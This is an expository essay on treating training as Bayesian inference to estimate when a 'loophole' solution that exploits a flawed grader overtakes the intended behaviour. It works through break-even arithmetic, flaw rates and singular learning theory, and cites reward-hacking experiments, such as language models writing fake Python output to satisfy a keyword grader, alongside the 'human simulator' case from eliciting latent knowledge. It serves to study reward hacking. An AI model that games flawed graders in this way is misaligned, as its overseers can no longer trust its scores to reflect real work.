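# Prior volume against fit: how much better a loophole must fit before training prefers it

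## Training as Bayesian inference, and what a loophole is

A machine-learning model learns from a training signal made up of labels, marks or rewards that grade its outputs. If the signal contains a systematic mistake, a different behaviour can score higher than the one its designers wanted, and it is not obvious which of the two training will produce.

Suppose a model reports the number of chairs in photographs of rooms, and a human grader marks its answers. The grader works quickly and always misses chairs that are mostly behind a table. The model could do well by counting all the chairs, or by giving the number the grader will mark as right, which leaves out any chairs mostly behind a table. Counting all the chairs is the *intended solution*, the behaviour the designers want the trained model to have. Matching the grader is an *exploit*, or *loophole solution*, which scores well by using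 a flaw in the training signal.

*Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (Christiano, 2021) uses an overlooked chair in this way to show how a bad label can push a model from answering honestly towards predicting what a human would say. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the same two solutions in a higher-stakes example, where an AI system guards a diamond while people watch through a camera. A "direct translator" reports what the system has worked out about the diamond. A "human simulator" reports what a person would conclude from the footage, so it says the diamond is safe even when a thief has tampered with the camera.

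One way to understand which solution a model learns is to treat training as Bayesian inference. Each solution the model could learn starts with some weight, and the training data raise or lower that weight according to how well the solution fits them.

### Parameters, loss and prior volume

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters; the largest networks have trillions. Training usually starts from random values and uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly in a direction that lowers a number called the loss. For a model that outputs probabilities, the standard loss on one example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the recorded answer. If the chair model puts 99% on "four" and the grader marks four as right, the loss is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01. If it had put only 1% on "four", the loss would be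 about 4.6.

The sum of these losses over the whole dataset is minus the natural logarithm of the *likelihood*, which is the probability that the model assigned to all the recorded answers together. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith and Le, 2017) gives the likelihood as e^(−H), where H is the total loss, so a lower loss means a higher likelihood. The unit of a natural logarithm is the *nat*. One bit is 0.693 nats, and a total loss one nat lower means a likelihood 2.718 times as high.

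Many parameter settings implement the same solution. The simplest reason, which Smith and Le mention, is that swapping a network's hidden units (the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer) doesn't change the function it computes. One of their test networks had a single layer of 800 hidden units, which can be arranged in 800! orders, a number with 1,977 digits, and every order gives the same function.

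Swapping units increases the volume of all solutions about equally, so the differences in volume come from slack, meaning weights that can vary without changing the network's output. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the basic case, in which the weights leading out of a unit are zero, so the weights leading into it can take any value without affecting anything downstream. A solution that leaves much of the network idle therefore covers a larger region of parameter space than one that needs every unit set precisely.

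The *prior volume* of a solution is the probability that randomly drawn starting parameters already implement it. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, write this for a function f as

$$P(f)=\int \mathbb{1}[f_\theta=f]\;p(\theta)\,d\theta ,$$

where θ stands for the parameters, p(θ) is the distribution from which training draws its starting point, and the indicator is 1 when the network with parameters θ computes f and 0 otherwise. Two networks almost never agree to the last decimal place, so Mingard and colleagues identify a function by the labels it gives on a fixed list of inputs. "Counts the chairs" is a solution in the same sense: it covers every parameter setting that gives the true count on the photographs in question. The volumes are wildly unequal, by hundreds of orders of magnitude in their experiments, with simple functions at the large end.

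An exploit can have more or less volume than the intended solution. In the chair example it probably has less, because it has to find the chairs and also identify which ones the grader overlooks. Christiano gives an example of the opposite, with invented figures: 1,000 bits to specify "predict the human's answer" and 10,000 bits to specify honest answering. The exploit takes fewer bits because a model that already predicts people can reuse that machinery. A solution that takes k bits to specify has a prior weight of 2^(−k), so his exploit starts with 2^9,000 times the weight of the intended solution, a lead of about 6,240 nats. The prior and the flawed signal both favor the exploit in that example, so there is no tradeoff between them. The hard case is an exploit that starts with far less prior weight than the intended solution but fits better.

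### Posterior odds

Write E for the exploit, I for the intended solution and D for the training data. Bayes' rule for the two of them is

$$\frac{P(E\mid D)}{P(I\mid D)}=\frac{P(E)}{P(I)}\times\frac{P(D\mid E)}{P(D\mid I)} .$$

In words, the *posterior odds* equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The prior odds are the ratio of the two prior volumes. The likelihood ratio records how much better or worse the exploit predicted the recorded answers. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

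$$\ln(\text{posterior odds})=\ln\frac{V_E}{V_I}+n\,(L_I-L_E),$$

where V is prior volume, n is the number of training examples and L is a solution's average loss per example. The difference L_I − L_E is the exploit's *fit advantage*, in nats per example. (This treats a solution as having a single likelihood. Strictly it has an average over all its parameter settings, some of which answer more confidently than others.)

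Smith and Le use the same rule to compare two models and set the prior ratio to one, as is usual, to avoid "unnecessary subjectivity". The ratio is less subjective for two solutions inside one network, because the distribution of starting parameters fixes it. Volume also enters their account as the "Occam factor", which is roughly the fraction of the prior parameter space consistent with the data.

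Suppose the exploit has a millionth of the intended solution's prior volume, so its log odds start at −13.8 nats. Suppose also that each solution gives its own answer a probability of 0.99 and, where the two disagree, gives the other's answer the remaining 0.01. On a photograph with a chair behind a table, the grader marks the lower count, which is the exploit's answer, as right. The likelihood ratio for this photograph is 0.99/0.01 = 99, so the exploit gains 4.6 nats and its odds rise from one in a million to about one in ten thousand.

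A photograph with every chair in plain view does not change the odds between the two solutions, because both put 99% on the same number and the likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.99 = 1. If examples are independent given the solution, the likelihood ratio for a dataset is the product of the ratios for each example, so every example on which the two solutions give identical probabilities contributes a factor of one. If 10,000 photographs include 100 with a hidden chair, only those 100 can shift the odds between the chair-counter and the grader-matcher. The other 9,900 still matter a great deal for ruling out models that cannot count chairs.

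Not every grading error helps the exploit. Suppose the grader also sometimes marks "six" as right at random, for no reason that shows in the photograph. Neither solution can predict these errors, so their fit worsens by the same amount and the odds between them stay the same. An exploit can only use errors that follow a pattern, which is why the mistake has to be systematic.

### A tie and a strictly better fit

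The designers could repair the signal by removing every photograph with a hidden chair, or by having the grader walk round each room. If they remove the photographs, a model that predicts the hasty grader and a model that counts chairs give the same answers throughout training, and differ only when someone later uses the system on a cluttered room. If the grader walks round each room, the grader's answer is the true count for every training photograph, so a model that predicts this more careful grader also fits the training data as well as the intended solution does.

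If L_I equals L_E, the second term in the sum is zero for any n, so even ten billion examples leave the odds unchanged. Mingard and colleagues make the same point about functions that match every training label, whose posterior probabilities differ only because of the prior. In work on AI safety, Christiano and colleagues write that if the human never errs, the direct translator and the human simulator have identical loss. The training procedure's "inductive bias", meaning its built-in preference among solutions that fit equally well, then has to decide between them. Equal loss is therefore desirable only if the prior favours the intended solution.

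A flawed signal breaks the tie in favour of the exploit. Gibbs' inequality, which Levine states in its general form, implies that no solution can achieve a lower loss on average than one whose probabilities match those of the process that produced the labels. An exploit that models the grader completely will therefore fit at least as well as the intended solution over enough data. Cleaner labels can still make a cruder exploit fit worse than the intended solution. Christiano suggests combining a fast labelling process with a slower and more reliable one, so that the slow labels penalise any model that has only learned to imitate the fast process. A model of the slow process would avoid that penalty, and it would fit better than the intended solution wherever the slow process made predictable errors.

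How much a single bad label matters depends on how one models the labels. Mingard and colleagues assume noiseless data, so their likelihood is one if a function matches every label and zero if it misses any. One overlooked chair would then give the intended solution zero weight, however large its prior volume. If the likelihood instead uses probabilities, each mismatch lowers the intended solution's log-likelihood by a finite number of nats, and by more when the solution is more confident in the true answer. We can weigh the loophole's fixed disadvantage in volume against its advantage in fit, which grows with the data, only with this second kind of likelihood.

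The *temperature*, T, sets how much fit counts relative to prior volume. T = 1 is Bayes' rule, and a lower T gives fit more weight. When engineers deliberately add random noise to training, more noise corresponds to a higher temperature and therefore more weight on the prior, as *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) explains.

### Three views, and a disputed picture

People who accept that an exploit can have less prior volume than the intended solution and still fit better disagree about which one training will produce. One view is that prior volume keeps exploits out, because the intended solution has so much more of it that realistic flaws never give an exploit enough of an advantage in fit. A related hope, which Christiano (2021) describes in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* as common among optimists, is that sufficiently capable models will generalise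 to answering honestly. The opposing view is that with enough data training will prefer the better fit, or in Christiano's words that "even a small advantage for the instrumental model will eventually dominate", where "the instrumental model" is his name for the exploit. A third view is that the outcome depends mainly on which solutions training can reach. Gradient descent moves through parameter space in small steps, so it will not find a solution that those steps never approach, whatever posterior odds Bayes' rule would give that solution.

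The third view is possible because the Bayesian picture is an idealisation. It holds exactly, at least in the limit, for gradient descent with a penalty on large weights and Gaussian noise of the right size added to each small step. If this procedure runs for long enough, the parameters visit each region in proportion to its posterior weight. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) derives this equivalence for a two-layer network. Ordinary training adds no such noise and runs only until the engineers stop it. Its randomness comes from estimating the gradient on small batches of examples, and Smith and Le note that this noise is uneven across directions and changes as the parameters change.

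To test how closely training matches Bayesian inference, Mingard and colleagues trained between ten thousand and a million copies of a network in each of their set-ups, counted how often each function came out, and compared the counts with an estimate of the Bayesian posterior. The two agreed closely, with smaller differences that depended on settings such as the batch size and optimiser. Their estimate of the posterior relied on an approximation that becomes exact only for infinitely wide networks.

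*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes two earlier sets of experiments with conflicting results. When Peleg and Hein drew random weights until a network fitted up to 32 training examples, the resulting networks generalised worse than those trained by gradient descent, which suggests that gradient descent adds a bias of its own. Yang and colleagues used much more data and found the largest volume at solutions that generalised about as well as trained networks or better. Pakman and colleagues tested dataset sizes between these two, training small image classifiers with two-valued weights on 30, 300 and 600 images. The advantage of gradient descent over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. This makes the Bayesian picture seem more plausible for large datasets, but 600 images is far from the scale of a modern language model, and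 Levine still lists the link between the Bayesian theory and gradient descent as an open problem.

Another limit of these comparisons is that they concern the choice between equally good fits. Mingard and colleagues, like Pakman and colleagues in their main results, looked at networks that had already fitted every training label, and among such networks only the prior makes one more probable than another. When a grader keeps missing chairs, the choice is between a solution with a large prior volume and one with a small volume that fits better.

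## How large the fit advantage must be: the break-even calculation

The three views disagree about what real training does, but they can share one piece of arithmetic about an ideal Bayesian learner. When the exploit has less prior volume than the intended solution, the log posterior odds start below zero. Each training example then adds the fit advantage, on average, so the two solutions draw level when these additions cancel the starting deficit:

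$$n^{*}=\frac{\ln (V_I/V_E)}{L_I-L_E}.$$

The number n* is the *break-even point*. With fewer examples the posterior favours the intended solution, and with more it favours the exploit. The formula sets the temperature to 1.

In the chair example, the exploit had a millionth of the intended solution's prior volume, a deficit of 13.8 nats, and each photograph with a hidden chair added 4.6 nats to its fit advantage. If one photograph in a hundred has a hidden chair, the fit advantage averages 0.046 nats per photograph, and the exploit breaks even after about 300 photographs. The odds in favor of the exploit are 0.97 to 1 after three hidden chairs and 96 to 1 after four.

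A break-even point exists only if the exploit fits strictly better. *Loss-Complexity Landscape and Model Structure Functions* (Kolpakov, 2026) shows this for any numerical measure of complexity by scoring each model as its loss plus a weight times its complexity. Two models tie when the weight equals the simpler model's extra loss divided by the other model's extra complexity, which is positive only if the more complex model has the lower loss. For a Bayesian learner, complexity is minus the logarithm of prior volume, and its weight is 1/n when loss is averaged over n examples. The weight shrinks as n grows, so the posterior can disfavor an exploit after 200 photographs and favor it after 400.

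The same trade-off appears when rules are compared by message length. *Minimum message length* picks the rule that gives the shortest message, which consists of the rule followed by the data encoded with its help. *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025) works through an example with a total of 17.5 bits: 12.1 for the rule, 2 to identify the three training examples, and 3.4 for their labels. The labels take 3.4 bits because the rule assigns 88% probability to each of its predictions and gets two right and one wrong. A longer rule that gets all three right can save at most those 3.4 bits, so it gives a shorter message only if it is less than 3.4 bits longer. With thousands of examples, a better fit can save enough bits to offset the length of a much longer rule.

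### From flaw rate to fit advantage

The fit advantage depends mainly on how often the training signal is wrong. The calculation is simplest with yes-or-no labels. Suppose the model only has to say whether a room has at least six chairs, and the hasty grader records the wrong answer on a fraction e of the photographs, called the *flaw rate*. In all of these photographs, the sixth chair is behind a table.

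The intended solution works out the true answer but has no means of telling which labels are wrong. Its best option is to hedge, putting probability 1 − q on the true answer and q on the other one. Its average loss is then

$$-e\ln q-(1-e)\ln(1-q),$$

which is lowest when q = e, so the best hedge matches the rate at which the labels are wrong. At that setting the average loss is

$$H(e)=-e\ln e-(1-e)\ln(1-e)$$

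nats per label, a quantity known as the *binary entropy*. The exploit predicts every recorded label, including the wrong ones, so its loss is close to zero and its fit advantage is about H(e). A badly hedged intended solution does worse. With a flaw rate of 1%, H(e) is 0.056, but an intended solution that puts 99.99% on the true answer has an average loss of 0.092. The figures below therefore show the intended solution at its best.

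An exploit might need 1,000 more bits to specify than the intended solution, about as much information as 125 characters of plain text. Its prior volume would then be smaller by a factor of 2^1,000, a deficit of 693 nats.

| Flaw rate | Fit advantage (nats per example) | Break-even point (examples) | Flawed examples among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.325 | 2,130 | 213 |
| 1% | 0.056 | 12,400 | 124 |
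| 0.1% | 0.0079 | 87,700 | 88 |
| 0.01% | 0.0010 | 679,000 | 68 |

The number of flawed examples matters much more than their rate. From the top of the table to the bottom, the flaw rate falls a thousandfold, but the number of flawed examples the exploit needs falls by only about two-thirds. Dividing H(e) by e shows why, because for small e each flawed example is worth about ln(1/e) + 1 nats to the exploit. The ln(1/e) is the intended solution's loss on the flawed label, which is 4.6 nats at a flaw rate of 1% and 6.9 nats at 0.1%, since a rarer mistake is more surprising. The extra 1 comes from hedging on the correct labels, because the intended solution loses about e nats on each and there are about 1/e of them for every flawed one.

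Cleaning the labels therefore helps less if the dataset grows at the same time. Designers who cut the flaw rate from 1% to 0.01% while moving from 100,000 examples to 10 million still have 1,000 flawed examples, about 15 times as many as it takes for training to prefer this exploit. To prevent that with a million examples, they would have to let through no more than about 65 flawed labels.

The change is also abrupt. At a flaw rate of 1%, the exploit's share of the posterior stays negligible for more than 12,000 examples. Then, within about 164 examples, the posterior goes from 99% on the intended solution to 99% on the exploit. Good behavior after 10,000 examples is therefore almost no evidence of which solution a Bayesian learner will prefer after 15,000.

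Real graders make mistakes at rates near the top of the table. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in the automatic graders that supply rewards for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and a score reinforces the better ones. On a set of mathematics problems, a rule-based grader rejected 10.4% of the correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language-model grader accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones.

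These error rates differ from flaw rates because an error counts towards the flaw rate only if it rewards the exploit and penalises the intended solution. One rule-based grader in the survey accepts answers that are off by one whenever the reference answer is 10,000 or more. A model that always calculates correctly still gets full marks from this grader, so a model that is off by one gains no advantage. Errors also have many causes, and an exploit benefits only from the errors it predicts. A grader that is wrong 10% of the time might have a flaw rate of 1% for one exploit and 0.01% for another.

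### Random and systematic errors

Two graders with the same error rate can make different kinds of mistakes. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) defines *random classification noise* as flipping every label with the same probability, below one half. In *malicious classification noise*, an adversary gets the chance to flip each label with that same probability and chooses whether to do so. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, make a similar distinction for reinforcement learning. They call an error random if, once the true reward is fixed, it does not depend on the question or the answer, and systematic if it does. The hasty grader's errors are systematic because they depend on where the chairs are.

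A solution can match random errors only by listing them. If en of the n labels are wrong, the number of possible lists is the number of ways to choose en items from n, and its logarithm is about nH(e). Specifying the list therefore takes about as many nats as the list saves. With 12,400 examples at a flaw rate of 1%, hedging adds 694 nats to the intended solution's loss. Picking out the right 124 examples takes 691 nats, and stating that there are 124 of them takes up to 9 more, so the list is worse by about 6 nats. A standard inequality for these counts guarantees that the list never saves more nats than it takes to specify, whatever n and e are.

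A rival cannot expect to match random errors by luck either. If the labels really are true answers with random flips at rate e, the hedging intended solution gives the exact probability of every possible dataset. For any other solution R, the average likelihood ratio over all these datasets is

$$\sum_D P(D\mid I)\,\frac{P(D\mid R)}{P(D\mid I)}=\sum_D P(D\mid R)=1 .$$

R's average posterior odds therefore equal its prior odds, no matter how many examples there are. A quantity that is never negative has at most a 1/k chance of reaching k times its average, so a rival that starts with odds of one in a million has at most a one-in-a-million chance of having even odds or better after any given number of examples. The same bound applies to a class of rivals, with their combined prior volume in place of R's.

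The rule for a systematic error, such as "leave out chairs that are mostly behind a table", takes the same number of bits to state for a hundred photographs as for a million. At a flaw rate of 1%, the exploit's fit advantage over a million photographs is 56,000 nats. Listing the errors would take about 56,000 nats, while a 1,000-bit rule takes 693. For any flaw rate above zero and any rule of finite length, the fit advantage exceeds the length of the rule once there are enough examples.

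Egashira and colleagues compared the two kinds of error by training two language models, with 1.7 billion and 7 billion parameters, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With a perfect grader, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%. Random errors at rates of 20% or 50% slowed learning but mostly left final accuracy about the same. They then had the grader reward any answer close enough to the true one. By about the fiftieth training step, nearly every answer earned a reward, and true accuracy stalled below the level reached with a perfect grader.

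In other runs the grader rewarded any response containing a chosen word. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy levelled off at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly". It fell to 0.6% when the word was "python", because the model learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number as the supposed output. When the grader instead rejected correct answers written in a particular format, the only effect was a delay while the model learned to use another format. The highest-scoring behaviour still included getting the sum right.

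These results agree with the calculation about which errors a model can exploit. They do not test its numbers, because nobody measured the prior volume of writing fake code, and a reward is not a log-likelihood. Most other evidence also agrees with the calculation. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of a grader's errors matters more than their rate. They report that one 7-billion-parameter model scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark after researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Exceptions include an 8-billion-parameter model that collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were flipped. The evidence also covers a narrow range of models, since 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

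### When one mismatch is enough

Under Mingard and colleagues' all-or-nothing likelihood, the number of flawed examples needed to break even falls from the 124 in the table to one, because a single mismatch rules out the intended solution.

In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2026) avoid this extreme when they apply Bayesian inference to computer programs that answer yes or no. A program without random steps gives its answer with certainty, so they mix each of its probabilities with a small fraction of a fifty-fifty guess, because "zero probabilities are not realistic". If the fraction is one in a million, the program gives the other answer a probability of one in two million, and each mismatch lowers the program's log-likelihood by 14.5 nats. An exploit with 1,000 extra bits then needs 48 mismatches to become more probable than the intended solution. If the fraction is one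 in a trillion, it needs 25. An intended solution that is nearly certain of its answers can therefore remain more probable than the exploit after a couple of dozen flawed labels, if its prior volume is large enough.

A network that has to match every label can still keep the intended behaviour by giving the true answer everywhere except on a memorised list of exceptions. The list lowers the log prior volume by about nH(e) nats, the same amount by which hedging lowers the log-likelihood. An exploit with 1,000 extra bits would therefore overtake this memorising solution at about the same point as before, about 12,400 examples at a flaw rate of 1%, provided that the network can store exceptions as compactly as an ideal code. The choice of likelihood then matters less than it first appears to, because the penalty for the flawed labels has moved from the likelihood to the prior.

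Memorising random errors also hurts accuracy on new examples. *Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length* (2023) analyses a learner that always picks the shortest description matching every training label exactly, errors included. With random label noise, its error rate on new examples stays above the lowest achievable level even with unlimited data. A solution that hedges avoids this problem because it doesn't have to reproduce the errors.

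### When the volume shrinks as the data grow

So far each solution has had a fixed volume. In a network with continuous parameters, the volume depends on how precisely the parameters have to be set, and more data requires more precision. Suppose a parameter setting's average loss is 0.01 nats above the lowest its solution can reach. Over 100 examples the gap adds up to 1 nat, so the setting still has more than a third of the best setting's likelihood. Over a million examples the gap adds up to 10,000 nats, and the setting contributes practically nothing.

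*Singular learning theory*, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, takes this into account. Let v(ε) be the prior volume of the settings whose average loss is within ε of the solution's best. For small ε, v(ε) is roughly proportional to ε^λ, where λ is the *learning coefficient*. Levine illustrates it with a single parameter w and a loss of w². The settings within ε of the best form an interval of length 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. If the data determine d parameters in this way, λ is d/2. It is smaller when some parameters can vary freely. In Levine's example with two parameters and a loss of a²b², either parameter can take any value while the other is zero. There λ is 1/2, whereas counting parameters would give 1.

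Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, express the learning coefficient, λ, in bits. Halving the tolerated excess loss divides the volume of parameter settings within that tolerance by 2^λ, so specifying one of them takes λ more bits. If λ is 50, each halving adds 50 bits.

With n examples, the settings that still count are those within about 1/n of the solution's best average loss. Their volume is roughly n^(−λ), and minus the logarithm of this is λ ln n. Adding the total loss gives Watanabe's formula for the *free energy* of a solution:

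$$F_n = nL+\lambda\ln n+\text{smaller terms}.$$

One of the smaller terms grows like ln ln n, and the remainder stays bounded. Free energy is minus the logarithm of a solution's weight (before rescaling so that all the weights sum to one), so the posterior favours the solution with the lowest free energy. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) splits free energy differently, into the expected total training loss under the posterior and the divergence of the posterior from the prior. The divergence measures how much information about the parameters had to come from the data.

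For the exploit and the intended solution, subtracting one free energy from the other gives

$$\ln(\text{posterior odds})\approx n\,(L_I-L_E)-(\lambda_E-\lambda_I)\ln n .$$

As Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) explain in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, the posterior at first prefers the simpler solution and switches to the more complex, better-fitting one when

$$\frac{n}{\ln n}>\frac{\lambda_E-\lambda_I}{L_I-L_E},$$

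a kind of switch that researchers have also observed in small transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

Suppose the exploit's learning coefficient is higher by 50 and its average loss is lower by 0.01 nats, the fit advantage that a flaw rate of about 0.13% would give. The ratio on the right is then 5,000, and n/ln n reaches 5,000 when n is about 54,500. At that point the better fit lowers the total loss by 545 nats, and the extra complexity adds a penalty of the same amount. About 71 of the examples are flawed, a count similar to those in the table.

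In the fixed-volume calculation, the exploit's log odds rise from the start. Here they first fall, reaching about −376 at 5,000 examples, because the penalty for precision initially grows faster than the benefit of the better fit. They return to zero at 54,500 examples and reach about +424 at 100,000. Because ln n grows far more slowly than n, the precision penalty delays the switch to the exploit but cannot prevent it.

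The formula leaves out any difference in volume that does not depend on n. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) derives a version for reinforcement learning, with *regret* (how far the average reward falls short of the best possible) in place of loss. It notes that the prior enters only through terms of constant size, which can matter a lot when n is small. They can matter at larger n too. If the exploit in the example also started with a constant deficit of 693 nats, the switch would come at about 128,000 examples instead of 54,500. Murfet and Troiani expect some of these lower-order terms to be significant when the solutions are programs, and point out that a simple solution with a slightly worse fit can dominate the posterior for small to moderate n.

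### What the calculation assumes

The break-even formula treats the examples as independent draws, but training data often contain near-copies, and the loss counts each copy in full. If every photograph appeared ten times, a dataset would reach 124 flawed examples with only 12 or 13 different flawed photographs. Graders' mistakes also cluster. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between a grader's failures on eight answers to the same question, although the difficulty of the question may explain part of this. Eight such answers carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones, by the usual formula for correlated samples.

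The calculation also compares only two fixed solutions, but a network can learn some of the grader's habits without the rest. Suppose the grader has two unrelated habits that each take 500 bits to describe, one causing errors on 0.9% of the examples and the other on 0.1%. A solution that has learned only the common habit overtakes the intended solution at about 7,200 examples, whereas the complete exploit would need 12,400 to match the intended solution. Adding the rare habit becomes worthwhile only at about 43,800 examples. A network may therefore learn an exploit one habit at a time, starting with the habit that causes the most errors.

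The flaw rate can change during training. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a grader without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained produces the answers, so a flaw rate measured at the start could be far too low by the end.

The free-energy formula applies only if each solution is at a local minimum of the loss. If the loss falls steadily along a path of small parameter changes from the intended solution to the exploit, the intended solution has no learning coefficient of its own to use in the formula.

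The largest assumption is that training favours each solution in proportion to its posterior weight, however small its volume. Drawing parameters at random would produce the intended solution about 10^301 times for each appearance of an exploit with 1,000 extra bits. Bayes' rule still gives such an exploit its exact posterior weight, but training may never reach it. Wang and Murfet call the idea that gradient descent finds the solutions the posterior favours "a hypothesis rather than a theorem". Their evidence for it comes from a 3-million-parameter language model and small networks that learn to classify strings of brackets.

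## The case that prior volume keeps exploits out

Someone who believes that the prior keeps exploits out can accept all of this arithmetic. They are betting that real exploits start with an enormous deficit in prior volume, and that real training sets are far too small for the exploits' better fit to make up for it.

The deficit could be enormous for an exploit that has to match human graders. The hasty grader's one habit might take few bits to describe, but human graders tire, trust confident answers, and know some subjects better than others. An exploit that matched all their marks would need a model of a person as well as a model of the task. If that took a million extra bits, then at a flaw rate of 1% the exploit would break even only after 12.4 million examples, 124,000 of them flawed.

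Sets of human-graded answers are often far smaller. With 100,000 answers and a flaw rate of 1%, an exploit that predicts every mark has a log-likelihood about 5,600 nats higher than the intended solution's. That offsets about 8,100 extra bits, or one kilobyte. A Bayesian learner with this dataset could prefer an exploit whose extra machinery fits into a kilobyte, but not one that needs a million-bit model of a person.

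The view is therefore more convincing for elaborate exploits than for crude ones. Egashira and colleagues rewarded any response containing the word "python", so the exploit consisted only of including that word. This may well take fewer bits to specify than doing the sums, in which case the exploit has the larger prior volume from the start.

### How strongly networks favour simple functions

Extra machinery reduces prior volume only if networks give complicated functions less volume than simple ones. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured this on a network small enough for random draws to produce the same function more than once. It had seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units each, and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so each function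 is a list of 128 answers, and there are 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) possible lists. They drew random parameters up to ten billion times and counted how often each list came up.

If the network had no preference among functions, ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same list twice. Instead, some lists kept coming up. The r-th most common function had a probability close to 1/(88.7r), so the most common one alone took up about 1% of the prior. The common functions were also the simple ones. As a measure of complexity, Valle Pérez and colleagues used how poorly a list compresses: 128 noes in a row compress very well, and 128 coin tosses hardly at all. The probabilities stayed under a bound of the form

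$$P(f)\le 2^{-aK(f)+b},$$

where K(f) is the complexity of the function, and a and b are constants that depend on the network. The most probable function of a given complexity therefore becomes exponentially rarer as the complexity rises. They found a similar relation between probability and complexity in a four-layer image network that labelled 1,000 photographs.

They estimate that the probabilities in the small network span 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolated, since ten billion draws are too few to measure a probability of one in 10^30, but the curve fitted well wherever they could check it. Thirty-nine orders of magnitude is only about 89 nats. In the chair example, each flawed label favored the exploit by 4.6 nats, so 20 flawed labels would outweigh the largest difference in volume between any two functions this network can compute. Larger tasks allow much larger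 differences, but volume and fit must both be measured in nats to tell which function wins.

Ordinary training practice may strengthen the preference, because engineers often penalise large weights. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that minimising the size of the weights amounts to "a very strong prior for algorithmic simplicity".

However, what sounds simple in English may not be simple for a network. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) points out that any predictor favours simplicity under some measure of description length, and argues that it is not very useful to treat this prior as a stand-in for a universal one. "Count the chairs" is a shorter instruction than "count the chairs the grader will notice", but that is very weak evidence about which has the larger prior volume. A chair mostly behind a table is hard for a network to see too. A network with a mediocre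 chair detector would miss many of the same chairs as the grader, and it might need less machinery than one that finds them all. Exploits that copy a grader's oversights could therefore be simpler than the intended solution, though exploits that depend on a grader's peculiar tastes probably aren't.

### Whether training inherits the preference

A preference in random networks can protect against exploits only if training preserves it. The main evidence that it does comes from *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, which compares trained networks with the Bayesian posterior. In the most detailed case, Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 handwritten digits to tell odd from even, and identified each function by its answers on 100 further digits. There are about 1.3 × 10^30 ways to label those 100 digits, all compatible with a perfect score on the training set.

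The experiment compared a million trained networks with a million samples from the estimated posterior. Both methods repeatedly found the same 913 functions, which accounted for 97.7% of the trained networks and 99.96% of the samples. A few tens of functions made up 90% of each. The average error on the 100 digits was 1.88% for the trained networks and 1.61% for the samples. Gradient descent came very close to sampling by volume in this experiment, but whether it does so generally is still in dispute.

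Agreement of this kind leaves open whether volume is the cause. Some other property of training might favour the same functions, and in most networks experimenters can't change the prior to find out. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, found a network in which they could. They again used functions of seven yes-or-no inputs, this time with ten layers of 40 units and the *tanh* activation function, which squashes each unit's output into the range from −1 to 1. When the starting weights of such a network are widely spread, tiny changes in the input cause large changes in the output, and the preference for simple functions weakens. Raising the standard deviation of the weights from 1 to 8 was enough to weaken it.

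Each version was trained on 64 of the 128 inputs, from 1,000 random starts, and tested on the other 64. On simple targets, the network with the weaker preference for simple functions made many more errors. On very complex targets, both did badly. The network with a standard deviation of 1 usually settled on functions simpler than the target, while the network with the weaker preference usually settled on functions more complex than the target.

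Even the weakened prior gave the simplest functions about 10^25 times the average probability. That wasn't enough, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, and the complex ones together outweighed the simple ones. In the network with the stronger preference, the preference for simplicity nearly cancelled the growth in the number of functions, so every level of complexity had a similar total probability. Similarly, an intended solution might have vastly more volume than any single exploit and still have less than all the exploits combined.

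Mingard and colleagues also predicted how complex the trained networks' functions would be, by multiplying prior and likelihood. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs agrees with m randomly chosen labels with a probability of about (1 − ε)^m. If it is wrong on 5% of inputs, it has roughly a 4% chance of matching all 64 training labels. For each level of complexity K, they averaged this probability over the five functions with the fewest errors and multiplied by the prior:

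$$P(K\mid S)\;\propto\;P(K)\,\big\langle(1-\varepsilon)^m\big\rangle .$$

The prediction captured the main features of what gradient descent found, for both versions of the network and for several targets and training-set sizes. Widely spread starting weights also change how gradient descent moves, so worse results alone could have had another cause. But the formula behind the prediction contains nothing about gradient descent, so it should not have predicted both outcomes unless volume mostly determined them.

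The evidence is weaker for larger networks. Spreading the starting weights more widely also hurt performance on handwritten digits and small photographs, but those networks were too large for anyone to calculate the likelihoods. Mingard and colleagues suspect much of the recent progress in large models such as GPT-4 comes from biases the optimiser adds.

### The volume of a trained language model

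Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated the volume of Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million parameters. They started from the trained parameters, moved in a random direction, and searched for the distance at which the model's predictions diverged from the original by 0.01 nats on average. They repeated this in many directions to estimate the size of the region in which the model behaves almost identically, and weighted the region by the distribution from which training draws its starting parameters.

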